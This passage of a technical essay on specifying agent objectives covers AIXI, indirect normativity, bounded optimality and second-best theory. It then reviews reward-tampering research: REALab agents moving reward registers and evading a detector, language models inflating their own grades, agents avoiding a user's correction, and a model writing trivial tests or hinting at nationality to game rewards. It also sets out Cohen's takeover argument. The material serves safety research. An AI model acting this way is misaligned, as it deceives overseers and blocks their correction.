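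To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map ψ in the other direction and requires that each model be able to simulate the other. Translating a state of the new model into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the prediction back should give nearly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also make the same predictions about what the agent will see. A computer program searches for the φ and ψ that minimise the total disagreement, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

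De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are in fact five positions. The best map from ten runs of the search was:

| New position | Old position, with probability |
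|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right-hand end of the new corridor gets utility 1 and the other positions get 0, as one would hope.

This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at the end. If the goal had been to stand at position 2 instead, the same map would give utility 1 to the new position 2 and about 0.5 to position 3. These exact values may be a sensible compromise, but the original goal doesn't settle whether the middle of a longer corridor is half as good, and the designers never considered the question.

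De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite-state models that share the same sensors and actions, and the search becomes impractical for large models. It offers a criterion for a change as deep as the one from atoms to quantum fields, but no workable procedure.

### Whether "having coffee" can be made exact

A more basic objection is that no one could write the first utility function either. The discussion *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* begins with a familiar example, a machine that gets 1 if you have coffee and 0 otherwise. People usually ask what would go wrong if a powerful system maximised this function. The questioner asks instead how anybody could give the system such a function at all, and considers five ways:

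1. Define "having coffee" by the positions and properties of atoms. Nobody knows how to begin, just as nobody would define a cat by a formula over pixels.
2. Tell the machine after each attempt whether you have coffee. This may work, but it is training, and no one has specified the function in advance.
3. Ask for it in English. The machine must then already have the goal of turning English sentences into formal objectives and maximising them, which is harder to formalise than coffee.
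4. Give it a formal version of the sentence. This assumes that such a version exists.
5. Point to human beings, who could devote themselves to maximising coffee. They would have to rely on their intuitions about what having coffee means, so they do not show that a formal definition is possible.

The questioner concludes that, if this is right, theorems about utility functions are irrelevant to real systems, and safety depends on how people train those systems.

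One respondent largely agrees, saying that most of the difficulty of alignment is getting to the point where we can give a machine formal preferences about the real world. Another cites the goals people already specify for programs that play Go or update a database, but the questioner had already excluded these cases because a won game of Go is itself a formal object. Formal languages such as temporal logic don't help either. They can require a parcel to arrive before noon, but someone still has to say what counts as a parcel arriving.

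An exact function can still be about coffee, even though the objection shows that no exact definition will match the everyday term. A trained image classifier is an exact function of pixels, although nobody could have written it by hand. It returns an answer even for a cup of cold dregs, which ordinary usage leaves undecided. But it scores images, so an agent could satisfy it with a photograph, and the objective is again over a signal. To avoid this, the classifier has to score states of the agent's model, and people would have to train it on states they may not understand. Hibbard's proposal is of this kind, because he thinks that no set of rules can adequately describe human values and that machines should learn them statistically. The resulting objective is exact, but people know it only through examples.

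### AIXI, an exactly defined agent

One can also define the ideal by a computation, which the machine then approximates as closely as it can. The best-known case is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI still maximises the sum of a reward signal, so AIXI would use the delusion box. Its definition is new in also covering learning and planning, so it determines everything about the agent's behaviour except how to break ties.

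At each step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which contains an observation and a reward r. If the agent's life lasts m steps, AIXI's action at step k is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Each symbol in parentheses is the variable that the maximum or sum runs over. Reading from the left, the agent picks the action that is best on average over the next percept, assuming that it will then pick the best action again, and so on to the end of its life. The function ξ supplies the weights for the averages. It considers every computer program that might be running the world:

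ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−length of q)

The sum covers all programs q that output the percepts e₁…eₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ. Each additional bit of length halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. A program drops out of the sum when its output differs from what AIXI observes.

No computer can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove this by contradiction:

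1. Suppose some program computes AIXI's actions.
2. Then another program can simulate a world that runs the first one as a subroutine. This world pays 0 for as long as the agent does exactly what AIXI would do. After the first deviation it pays 1 for ever.
3. The world is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight w greater than zero.
4. In this world AIXI receives 0 at every step and learns to expect 0, so its estimate of its own future value eventually falls below w.
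5. But AIXI also knows that deviating would be worth at least w, because this world has at least that weight and would pay 1 from then on. An agent that maximises value would deviate, and AIXI by definition never does what AIXI would not do.

Some incomputable functions are easier to approximate than others. Leike and Hutter ask whether AIXI is at least *limit computable*, meaning that a program could keep revising its answer until it settled on the right one, though nobody could tell when it had. They hold that an ideal that fails this test is useless as a guide to practical research. The original version of AIXI, which has an endless life, fails it, at least for some choices of the computer that runs the programs q.

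They identify two causes, one of which is ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, a machine can calculate both to ever more decimal places without establishing that they are equal. Ties don't matter if an ε-optimal policy is good enough, since the machine then only has to estimate each value to within ε/2 and choose the action with the highest estimate.

The other cause is that some of the programs q stop producing percepts, as if the world had ended, and the original definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the world, and another gives 0.01 followed by zero reward forever, the original AIXI chooses the second. Leike and Hutter instead count every reward the agent receives, and show that an ε-optimal version is then limit computable. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states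 the result for every choice of weights that a program can approximate from below.

For some choices of the underlying computer, no program can get within 1/9 of AIXI's value. A limit-computable agent's estimate of the best action eventually becomes good enough, but a robot that has to turn left or right now must act on its current estimate, and the theorem does not bound the error of that estimate. The difficulty comes from learning in a world that could be any program. If the agent already knows the world's program and the world never ends, an ordinary program can compute an ε-optimal policy by ignoring rewards beyond some distant step.

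### Utility as the result of reflection that nobody carries out

An ideal computation can also define what the agent should want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for the idea of specifying a process that would work out the right values, instead of specifying the values. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned it into a mathematical definition. A later essay, *Indirect decision theory*, gives the short version, in which the utility of a world w is

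U(w) = the rating that the essay's author would give w after reflecting under ideal conditions

The 2012 definition first uses recorded data about a particular person to specify mathematically how that person would respond in any situation. It then describes a hypothetical situation in which the person has an enormously powerful computer and as much time as they need. The utility function is whatever they would eventually write down. The definition amounts to a program that would output this function, but nobody is expected to run it. The AI has to reason about what the output would be, much as one can know that 3 to the power of a billion is odd without calculating it.

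The definition avoids the problem of coffee, since the person in the hypothetical situation can work out what "having coffee" should mean in a quantum world. All the vagueness is now in the AI's estimate of what that person would conclude, and it isn't clear that any system could estimate this well. The answer also depends on how someone would behave after an extremely long time in circumstances no human has experienced. Christiano didn't think the proposal was an adequate solution, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a system pursued it without restrictions.

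### The best program for a given machine

AIXI's definition says nothing about the time its calculations take. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that a standard no machine can meet is the wrong foundation for the field. They compare two definitions. A perfectly rational agent behaves according to the function f, from everything it has perceived to an action, with the highest value V in the environments E:

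f_opt = arg max V(f, E), over all functions f

A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program l that its machine M can run:

l_opt = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l for M

V depends on what happens in the world while the program runs on that machine, so it reflects the actual effects of slow thinking. A chess program that searches every line to the end would choose a perfect move but lose on time under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian remark that such a program might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, 2 to the power of about 67 million. At least one of them has the best expected result in tournament play, so an optimal program exists by definition.

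They work out a small example of a machine that must read the postcode on each letter and route it before the next one arrives. It has three procedures for reading a postcode, with expected scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The next letter arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds. The slowest procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The middle one gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although it reads postcodes less well. Running all three one after another, from fastest to slowest, and using the best answer available when the next letter arrives also gives 0.25.

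This standard is exact and some program meets it, but finding that program is hard. Russell and Subramanian say they can't yet name the best chess program for an 8-megabyte PC. They therefore also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality, which roughly requires a program, given a machine faster by some constant factor, to do as well as the best program does on the original machine. Bounded optimality also leaves the choice of objective open. The designer chooses the utility function, which scores histories of the world, and so still has to decide what counts as a delivered parcel.

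### Whether nearer to an ideal is always better

In the postcode example, the most accurate reading procedure makes the worst program of those compared. Russell and Subramanian suspected but did not prove that this happens more widely, and that adding shortcuts to a design for a perfect reasoner may be a poor way to start building a good bounded agent.

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a theorem about a similar question in economics. If an economy must satisfy several conditions to reach its best possible state, and something prevents one of them from holding, it is in general no longer best to satisfy the others, even if they can still be met. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) points out that the proof concerns maximisation in general and assumes nothing about economics.

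Suppose a team has 12 weeks to divide between the robot's scanner, its navigation and its gripper. The robot is useless if any of these is missing, so let the score be the product of the weeks spent on each. The best division is 4 weeks each, for a score of 64. At this optimum, each pair of jobs gets equal time. Now suppose that an insurer requires twice as much time for navigation as for the scanner. If the scanner gets s weeks, navigation gets 2s and the gripper 12 − 3s, so the score is

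s × 2s × (12 − 3s) = 24s² − 6s³

which is highest at s = 8/3. The team could instead have kept one of the other two equalities from the ideal plan:

| Plan | Scanner | Navigation | Gripper | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, without the insurer's rule | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Best under the rule | 2.67 | 5.33 | 4 | 56.9 |
| Under the rule, gripper equal to navigation | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 55.3 |
| Under the rule, gripper equal to scanner | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |

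Either equality is still possible, but both cost points.

The conclusion depends on the kind of constraint. Wiens stresses that the theorem concerns constraints that upset the balance between two quantities, and that other constraints can leave the remaining balances unchanged. If the insurer had only limited the scanner to 3 weeks, the best plan would give the scanner 3 weeks and navigation and the gripper 4.5 weeks each, so those two would still get equal time, as in the ideal.

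It also depends on how the quantities interact. If we add the battery as a fourth job and multiply its weeks into the score, the gripper and the battery should still get equal time under the insurer's original rule, because neither affects how scanner work trades off against navigation work. Economists call this independence separability, which Wiens describes as a very restrictive assumption. It would probably be rare in a robot too, where a better map may reduce the need for a good camera.

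Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, adds that the theorem is about ratios and shows little about whether we should try to approximate an ideal. The example supports this. Under the rule, the gripper still gets its ideal 4 weeks. The permitted plan closest to 4, 4 and 4 in ordinary distance is about 2.57, 5.14 and 4.29, which scores 56.7, almost as much as the best plan.

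Distance from the ideal can mislead in other cases. Schwarz imagines a quantity whose ideal value is 7 when only values below 6 are possible. The best possible value may be 2, if the score dips between 2 and 7. He thinks closeness is a good guide when the features are valuable in themselves, contribute separately to the total, and are always better in greater amounts. But the features of an ideal reasoner, such as searching every line of play to the end, are valuable for their results and compete for the same computing time.

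A designer often does not know how the parts of a system interact. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that under such ignorance one should keep to the ideal rules. If losses grow at an increasing rate with distance from the best setting, and that setting is equally likely to lie in either direction, then a step in the wrong direction loses more than a step in the right direction gains. Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, replies that the same reasoning applies wherever one starts, so it favours leaving things as they are, whether or not they follow the ideal rules. He also doubts that losses keep accelerating, because even an enormous tax on peanuts could not reduce the welfare of a whole economy to zero. Once losses start to level off, a small step in a random direction gains more on average than it loses. If Lipsey is right, a designer who does not know how the parts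 interact has no general reason to add one more feature of AIXI to a real agent, and has to run both versions on the machine to find out whether it helps.

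## When the agent can alter the device that computes its reward

The parcel robot can reach the scanners that count its deliveries, and it may learn that one of them gives reward more often after being bumped in a certain spot. Such tampering differs from exploiting a badly written reward, which the robot can do without altering the device.

### Why an ordinary MDP leaves this out

An MDP contains only one reward, r(s, a), which is both what the robot receives and the measure of how good its policy is. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) calls this the secure feedback assumption. To describe tampering, a model needs both the number the scanner sends and the number of real deliveries. Adding every wire in the scanner to the state would not help, because the MDP would still have only one reward. If r is the number the scanner sends, a robot that rewires the scanner to send higher numbers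 counts as having a very good policy. If r counts real deliveries, the robot receives the correct count whatever has happened to the scanner.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, supplied the missing one. Their corrupt reward MDP is a list of six items:

(S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C)

S and A are the states and actions, R is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, and T gives the transition probabilities. Ṙ(s) is the true reward in state s. The corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

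R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

C_s leaves the true reward unchanged in states where the scanner works, but returns 1 in a state where the robot has jammed the scanner's trigger, whatever the true reward is. The agent learns from the observed reward R̂, but its regret is calculated only from the true reward Ṙ.

The corrupt feedback MDP of Kumar and colleagues also covers other kinds of feedback, such as ratings and demonstrations. At each step the agent takes an action and also submits a query k, for example "how good would it be to turn left?" A feedback function δ, which the agent's designer chooses, gives the answer d. The agent receives a possibly corrupted version:

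d = δ(s, k), and the agent observes c(s′, k, d)

Here s′ is the state after the action, so an action can affect the reward reported for it. The model includes the true reward only to evaluate the agent, which never sees it.

### What an agent can learn from a corrupted reward

If corruption can take any form, the observed rewards are useless. Everitt and colleagues prove this for an agent that must allow for every possible true reward function, with values evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and every possible corruption function. For any policy, there is then a world in which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have in any world. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

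1. Take a world with true reward Ṙ and corruption function C. In its mirror image the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s), and the corruption function turns its input x into 1 − x before applying C.
2. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.
3. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to t. If it collects G in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror image.
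4. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can collect in the original. The highest total in the mirror image is then t − m. The agent's regrets are M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m, which add up to M − m.
5. At least one of them is therefore (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is the largest possible regret in the original world, choosing the world where it is greatest gives the result.

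If the scanner at room 12 reports 1 and the one at room 14 reports 0, both may be working, or both may be reporting the opposite of the truth. The robot can't determine which by taking more readings from the same scanners.

This isn't very surprising, because an unrestricted corruption function removes any connection between the observed and true rewards. The same paper has a more troubling result, which holds even when only a few states are corrupt, the agent can move freely, and many states have high true reward. It concerns an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence of it. If n states might be corrupt, the agent's worst-case regret can still be 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, or 0.99 for n = 100. Two corrupt states are enough for this to happen, because the state the agent comes to prefer may have the lowest true reward while the state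 that looks worst has the highest. Trying to maximise the true reward does not prevent this if the agent has no independent way to check what it observes.

### A reward made of two blocks

To find out whether trained agents actually tamper, Kumar and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, built REALab. It is a simulated 3D world in which feedback reaches the agent only through physical objects called registers. The usual register consists of a base block and an offset block, and the distance between them along one axis represents a number. One step works like this:

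1. The agent acts, and a program computes the feedback, say 1 for collecting an apple.
2. The program places the offset block at that distance from the base block's original position.
3. The simulated physics advances. The agent may have pushed, carried or thrown either block.
4. The agent reads the distance between the blocks as its reward and learns from it.

Moving the offset block corrupts only the next reading, because the program then puts the block back, while moving the base block corrupts every later reading. The blocks can stand for any feedback channel, including a human rater whose opinions the agent can influence.

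In the task Unlock Door, small apples worth 1 lie around a large room. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained neural networks on this task. They counted an episode as tampering if the register's reading ever differed from the correct value by more than 10. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. It tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. An agent that directly received the true reward earned an average of 14.8. It had nothing to gain from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, which gives a rough estimate of how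 often accidents happen.

Two other agents behaved differently. One learned to imitate a demonstrator, so it gathered apples and left the blocks alone. The other learned to maximise only the rating for its next action. Each rating took the action's long-term consequences into account. This agent gathered apples until its route brought it next to a register, then picked the register up and carried it.

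Penalising tampering did not prevent it. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every tampering episode of an agent it had not been trained on. They then trained a new agent, penalising it whenever the detector signalled possible tampering and ending the episode if the signal was strong. The new agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode.

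Most of these figures average only two training runs, and the ordinary agent's tampering rate varied by 20% across three runs. The designers had also put the blocks within easy reach. The experiments therefore show that an agent trained in the ordinary way can find and exploit an easy way to tamper, but not how often real systems have one.

### Language models that grade themselves

For a language model, the register can be as simple as its own grade. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. David Africa works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The experiment compared three set-ups:

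| Set-up | Does the model grade its answer? | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Each run lasted 500 rounds. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control set-up. The gap between the model's grade and the external score reached about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

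In the honest set-up, where the grade had no effect on the reward, the gap between the grade and the external score was already about 0.55 for summaries, so the link to the reward accounts for roughly the remaining 0.37. Part of the 0.55 may arise because the external score measures overlap with a reference summary, and so undervalues good summaries that use different words. For arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap in the honest set-up was close to zero or negative.

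Africa and Ting caution that larger models might not inflate the grades they give themselves, or might do so more subtly. Separating these grades from the reward may also not be enough to prevent inflation if a model has information that people use its grades to decide whether to deploy it.

### Whether an advanced agent would intervene

The agents in REALab found the blocks by trial and error. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would reach the same result by reasoning. Suppose the robot gets a reward whenever a parcel reaches its addressee, and has to work out what the reward is for. The reward might depend on deliveries or on the scanner's signal, and in normal use both hypotheses predict the same rewards. If the robot holds a spare label in front of the scanner and gets a reward,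 that is evidence against the delivery hypothesis. But no observation can count against the signal hypothesis, because the robot only ever observes the signal.

Cohen's later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, counts six assumptions in the argument. In outline, they are as follows, each with an objection:

1. *The agent generates hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person.* It will therefore think of the signal hypothesis. A system could be excellent at planning routes without having any concept of a scanner, so the argument does not cover narrow systems.
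2. *It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of learning.* However, a system that training has shaped with rewards need not plan to obtain them. Whether models optimise reward at all is among the topics of Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. This assumption is probably the most doubtful one for present language models.
3. *It has no strong initial bias against the signal hypothesis.* Designers could try to build in such a bias, for example with an objective that scores parcels in the agent's world model, but they would then have to define a parcel.
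4. *Testing the hypotheses costs little.* People could make a test expensive by switching the robot off after the first false scan. An agent that expects this may simply wait until it can run the test safely.
5. *With a rich enough set of actions, it is probably possible to intervene, unless there are theoretical reasons why not.* The absence of such reasons is weak evidence about any particular machine. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* accepts that the assumption fails for simple systems with restricted actions, but points out that internet access could make many complex actions possible.
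6. *An advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker opponent in a game that it can win.* The opponents here are the people who want to protect the reward. But a weaker player with a large enough head start can win, and people may have other AI systems on their side.

A numerical example illustrates the fourth assumption. If the robot delivers a parcel every 10 steps and γ = 0.99, the value of honest delivery is about 9.46. A failed test that takes one step delays every later reward and lowers that value by about 0.09. If the test succeeds and the robot can then collect a reward of 1 at every step, the value is 100. The test is therefore worthwhile if the robot assigns the signal hypothesis a probability above about 0.1%, provided nobody punishes the attempt.

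Intervention leads to catastrophe only if the agent also has a long planning horizon. An agent that wants to keep its reward high for as long as possible can always use more energy to guard against interruption. According to the University of Oxford's summary, Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. An agent that cares only about the next few minutes would have much less reason to compete for energy. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness, imitation and several other possible remedies, and have concerns about all of them.

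### Judging the future by the present reward function

One remedy changes which reward function the agent uses when it plans. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse it with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent has an instrumental goal to change something if it can do so and the change would raise its reward. It can have such a goal only if the diagram contains a path of arrows from one of its actions, through the thing it changes, to a reward, though such a path does not guarantee that the goal exists.

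Let Θₜ be the implemented reward function at time t, and let R(Sₜ; Θₜ) be the reward it gives to state Sₜ. A standard agent maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

It can raise this sum by changing a later Θₜ. An agent that plans at time k with its present reward function maximises instead

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Suppose the robot could install software that counts every scan twice. Installing it would gain the robot nothing under its present reward function, because the robot would make no more deliveries with the software than without it.

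The agent may still want to protect its present function from correction. Everitt and colleagues show this in a small grid with rocks and diamonds, where the designers want diamonds but the implemented function starts out rewarding rocks. The agent can reverse the reward for rocks or diamonds by stepping on certain squares. If it passes the user's square, the user corrects the function. Three agents behave as follows:

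| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Standard | Makes both rocks and diamonds count positively, then collects both |
| Uses the present function and expects its later actions to follow later functions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the present function and plans as if it will always follow that function | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The last agent plans on a false assumption about its own future, which is why it has no reason to prevent the correction.

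The result for this agent requires that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. For the agent that avoids the user, the result also requires that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. These conditions can fail, for example when other agents can read a robot's reward function. The robot may then have an incentive to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

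The remedy also does not protect the reward function's inputs. An agent could tape a picture of a diamond over its camera without altering the function. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine the remedy with Hibbard's proposal to score the agent's beliefs about the world, which works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

They also consider an agent that treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward. Under similar assumptions, it gains from making the feedback more informative but not from making it more favourable. That incentive could still be dangerous if the agent decided to interrogate the user by force. The agent also needs a correct model of how feedback relates to the intended reward, and it can't learn that model from its data because it never observes the intended reward.

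### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Many trained agents have no explicit plan in which to hold a reward function fixed, so another approach is to change where their feedback comes from. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that an agent can learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward from enough other states. If at most q states are corrupt, more than 2q observations of each reward, each from a different state, are enough (three when q is 1), because the majority must be correct.

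Uesato and colleagues developed a version for neural networks called decoupled approval. At each step the agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out. It also draws a second action independently from the same policy and asks a supervisor how good that one would be. It learns only from the supervisor's answer.

Suppose the robot is at a door and can hand over the parcel, which has an approval of 1, or shake the scanner, which has an approval of 0. Shaking the scanner adds 5 to whatever feedback comes next. At the moment the robot chooses each action half the time:

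| Average feedback on | If the query is the action taken | If the query is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over the parcel | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 |
| Shaking the scanner | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |

In the ordinary setup, training favours shaking the scanner. With independent queries, the robot still shakes the scanner half the time at first, but the extra 5 is equally likely to go to either query, so handing over the parcel still scores 1 more on average, however often the robot shakes the scanner.

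The general proof assumes that corruption adds an amount that depends on the state but not on the query. Let that amount be c(s′). A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the policy in proportion to the feedback times ∇ log π(k | s), the direction that makes the queried action k more likely. Since k is independent of the action that led to s′, the average contribution of the corruption is

E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0

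The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. On average, the agent therefore learns as if there were no corruption.

In Unlock Door, Uesato and colleagues tested this with policy gradients and with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
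| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes, so most of the reduction in tampering came from switching to approval and maximising it one step at a time. Decoupling roughly halved the remaining tampering for the Q-learning agent, and reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering to the rate at which it would happen by accident.

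The approval in these experiments came from a network that had learned from the true rewards. A human supervisor would be less accurate and would have to judge actions that nobody carried out. The assumption about corruption is also strong, and it fails if taking an action raises the feedback specifically on queries about that action, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is good. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method still works if the agent rarely chooses such actions, but have not proved it.

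### Optimising one step at a time

The short horizon that helped in REALab is the basis of MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to choose the action with the highest immediate score:

π(s) = arg max [ r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a) ], over all actions a

Here r_I is the ordinary reward for the step, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still follow long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. A step that only prepares for tampering receives no reward from the tampering that follows.

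One test of this uses a grid with two boxes, where the agent is meant to push one into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box pushed in adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole before the episode ends. The intended plan gives a reward of 1 − 0.01n over n steps, whereas blocking the camera gives 2 − 0.01m over m steps. Blocking the camera therefore gives more reward unless it takes at least 100 more steps.

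An agent that optimised over a long enough horizon blocked the camera, but an agent with a horizon of one step, which is MONA, pushed in a single box as intended. The approval came from the value function of a policy that already did the task properly, so it reflected a good plan from the start. Farquhar and colleagues then added noise to the approval. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizons without tampering.

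In one experiment with language models, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote its own tests for a programming problem and then earned a reward for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the reward for passing the tests did not influence how the model wrote them, and the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

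The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In another task, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them using only its summaries. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, but with MONA it did not. The hints returned when the researchers based the approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The model then earned approval for summaries that led the copy to the rewarded decision, even though no overseer had judged those summaries good.

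MONA's protection applies only to tampering that takes several steps. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about a single action, or by writing code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right outputs. MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They wrote in 2025 that the systems of the time probably did not need MONA. For more capable systems, they recommend making each step too small to do unacceptable harm. If a robot could switch off every scanner in the building with a single command, that command would be too large a step.

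## Why training does not install the objective exactly

Even if the robot can't reach any scanner and the scanners read every parcel correctly, training can still produce a robot that does not maximise its reward. The computer that runs the finished network adds a further error by rounding the network's numbers.

### The objective satisfaction assumption

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as a way to produce agents that maximise their expected return. Maier and colleagues call the belief behind such descriptions the *objective satisfaction assumption*. It holds that a trained model achieves the best possible score on its training objective. Let L(f) be the average loss of a model f over the situations it will meet in use, where a lower loss is better. If f̂ is the model that comes out of training, the assumption is

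f̂ ∈ arg min L(f), over all functions f

Let f⋆ be the best function of any kind. The excess loss is L(f̂) − L(f⋆). If a policy's loss is defined as minus its value, its excess loss is its regret.

A network can represent only some functions. Its training data are a finite sample of the situations it will meet, and the training program usually stops before it has found the best fit even to that sample. To separate these effects, let f_net be the best function that the network can represent, and let f_data be the one that fits the training data best. Adding and subtracting the losses of these two functions splits the excess loss into three parts:

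L(f̂) − L(f⋆) = [L(f̂) − L(f_data)] + [L(f_data) − L(f_net)] + [L(f_net) − L(f⋆)]

From left to right, the brackets contain the optimisation error, the estimation error and the approximation error.

For a small example, suppose that part of the robot's program predicts how fast the battery drains at a speed x. All speeds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the true drain is x², and the loss is the squared error of the prediction. The model has a single weight θ and can only predict θx, a straight line through zero. Its average loss is then

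L(θ) = 0.0125 + (θ − 0.75)² / 3

The best line has θ = 0.75 and a loss of 0.0125, while the function x² has a loss of zero. The training data consist of two measurements, a drain of 0.25 at speed 0.5 and a drain of 1 at speed 1. The line that fits them best has θ = 0.9, and its loss over all speeds is 0.02. Training starts at θ = 0 and moves towards 0.9, so the result depends on where it stops:

| θ when training stops | Optimisation error | Estimation error | Approximation error | Excess loss |
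|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0600 | 0.0075 | 0.0125 | 0.0800 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.0125 | 0.0200 |
| 0.75 | −0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.0125 | 0.0200 |

The third row shows that the optimisation error can be negative, because a run that stops early may do better in use than the best fit to the data. Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative, but their conclusion still holds. The trained model is always one that the network can represent, so the excess loss is never below the approximation error. Larger networks reduce that error, and theorems show that large enough ones can approximate a broad class of functions as closely as one likes, but a network of finite size generally still has some approximation error.

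The estimation error differs from the other two because it changes what the training program optimises. With θ = 0.9 the program has found the exact optimum, but for two measurements instead of all speeds. Training programs also often add a penalty for complicated functions, so the quantity they minimise deliberately differs from the objective. A system in use can change the situations it meets, as when a recommender's suggestions alter its users' tastes, so even a good sample goes out of date. Maier and colleagues argue that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose systems.

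### A small loss is compatible with different goals

The excess loss is an average, so it is a poor measure of behaviour in rare situations. If two policies behave identically in 999 situations out of 1,000, and the loss in each situation lies between 0 and 1, their average losses differ by at most 0.001, whatever they do in the remaining one. If that situation never occurs in training, their training losses are equal, and more data that also lacks it will not distinguish them.

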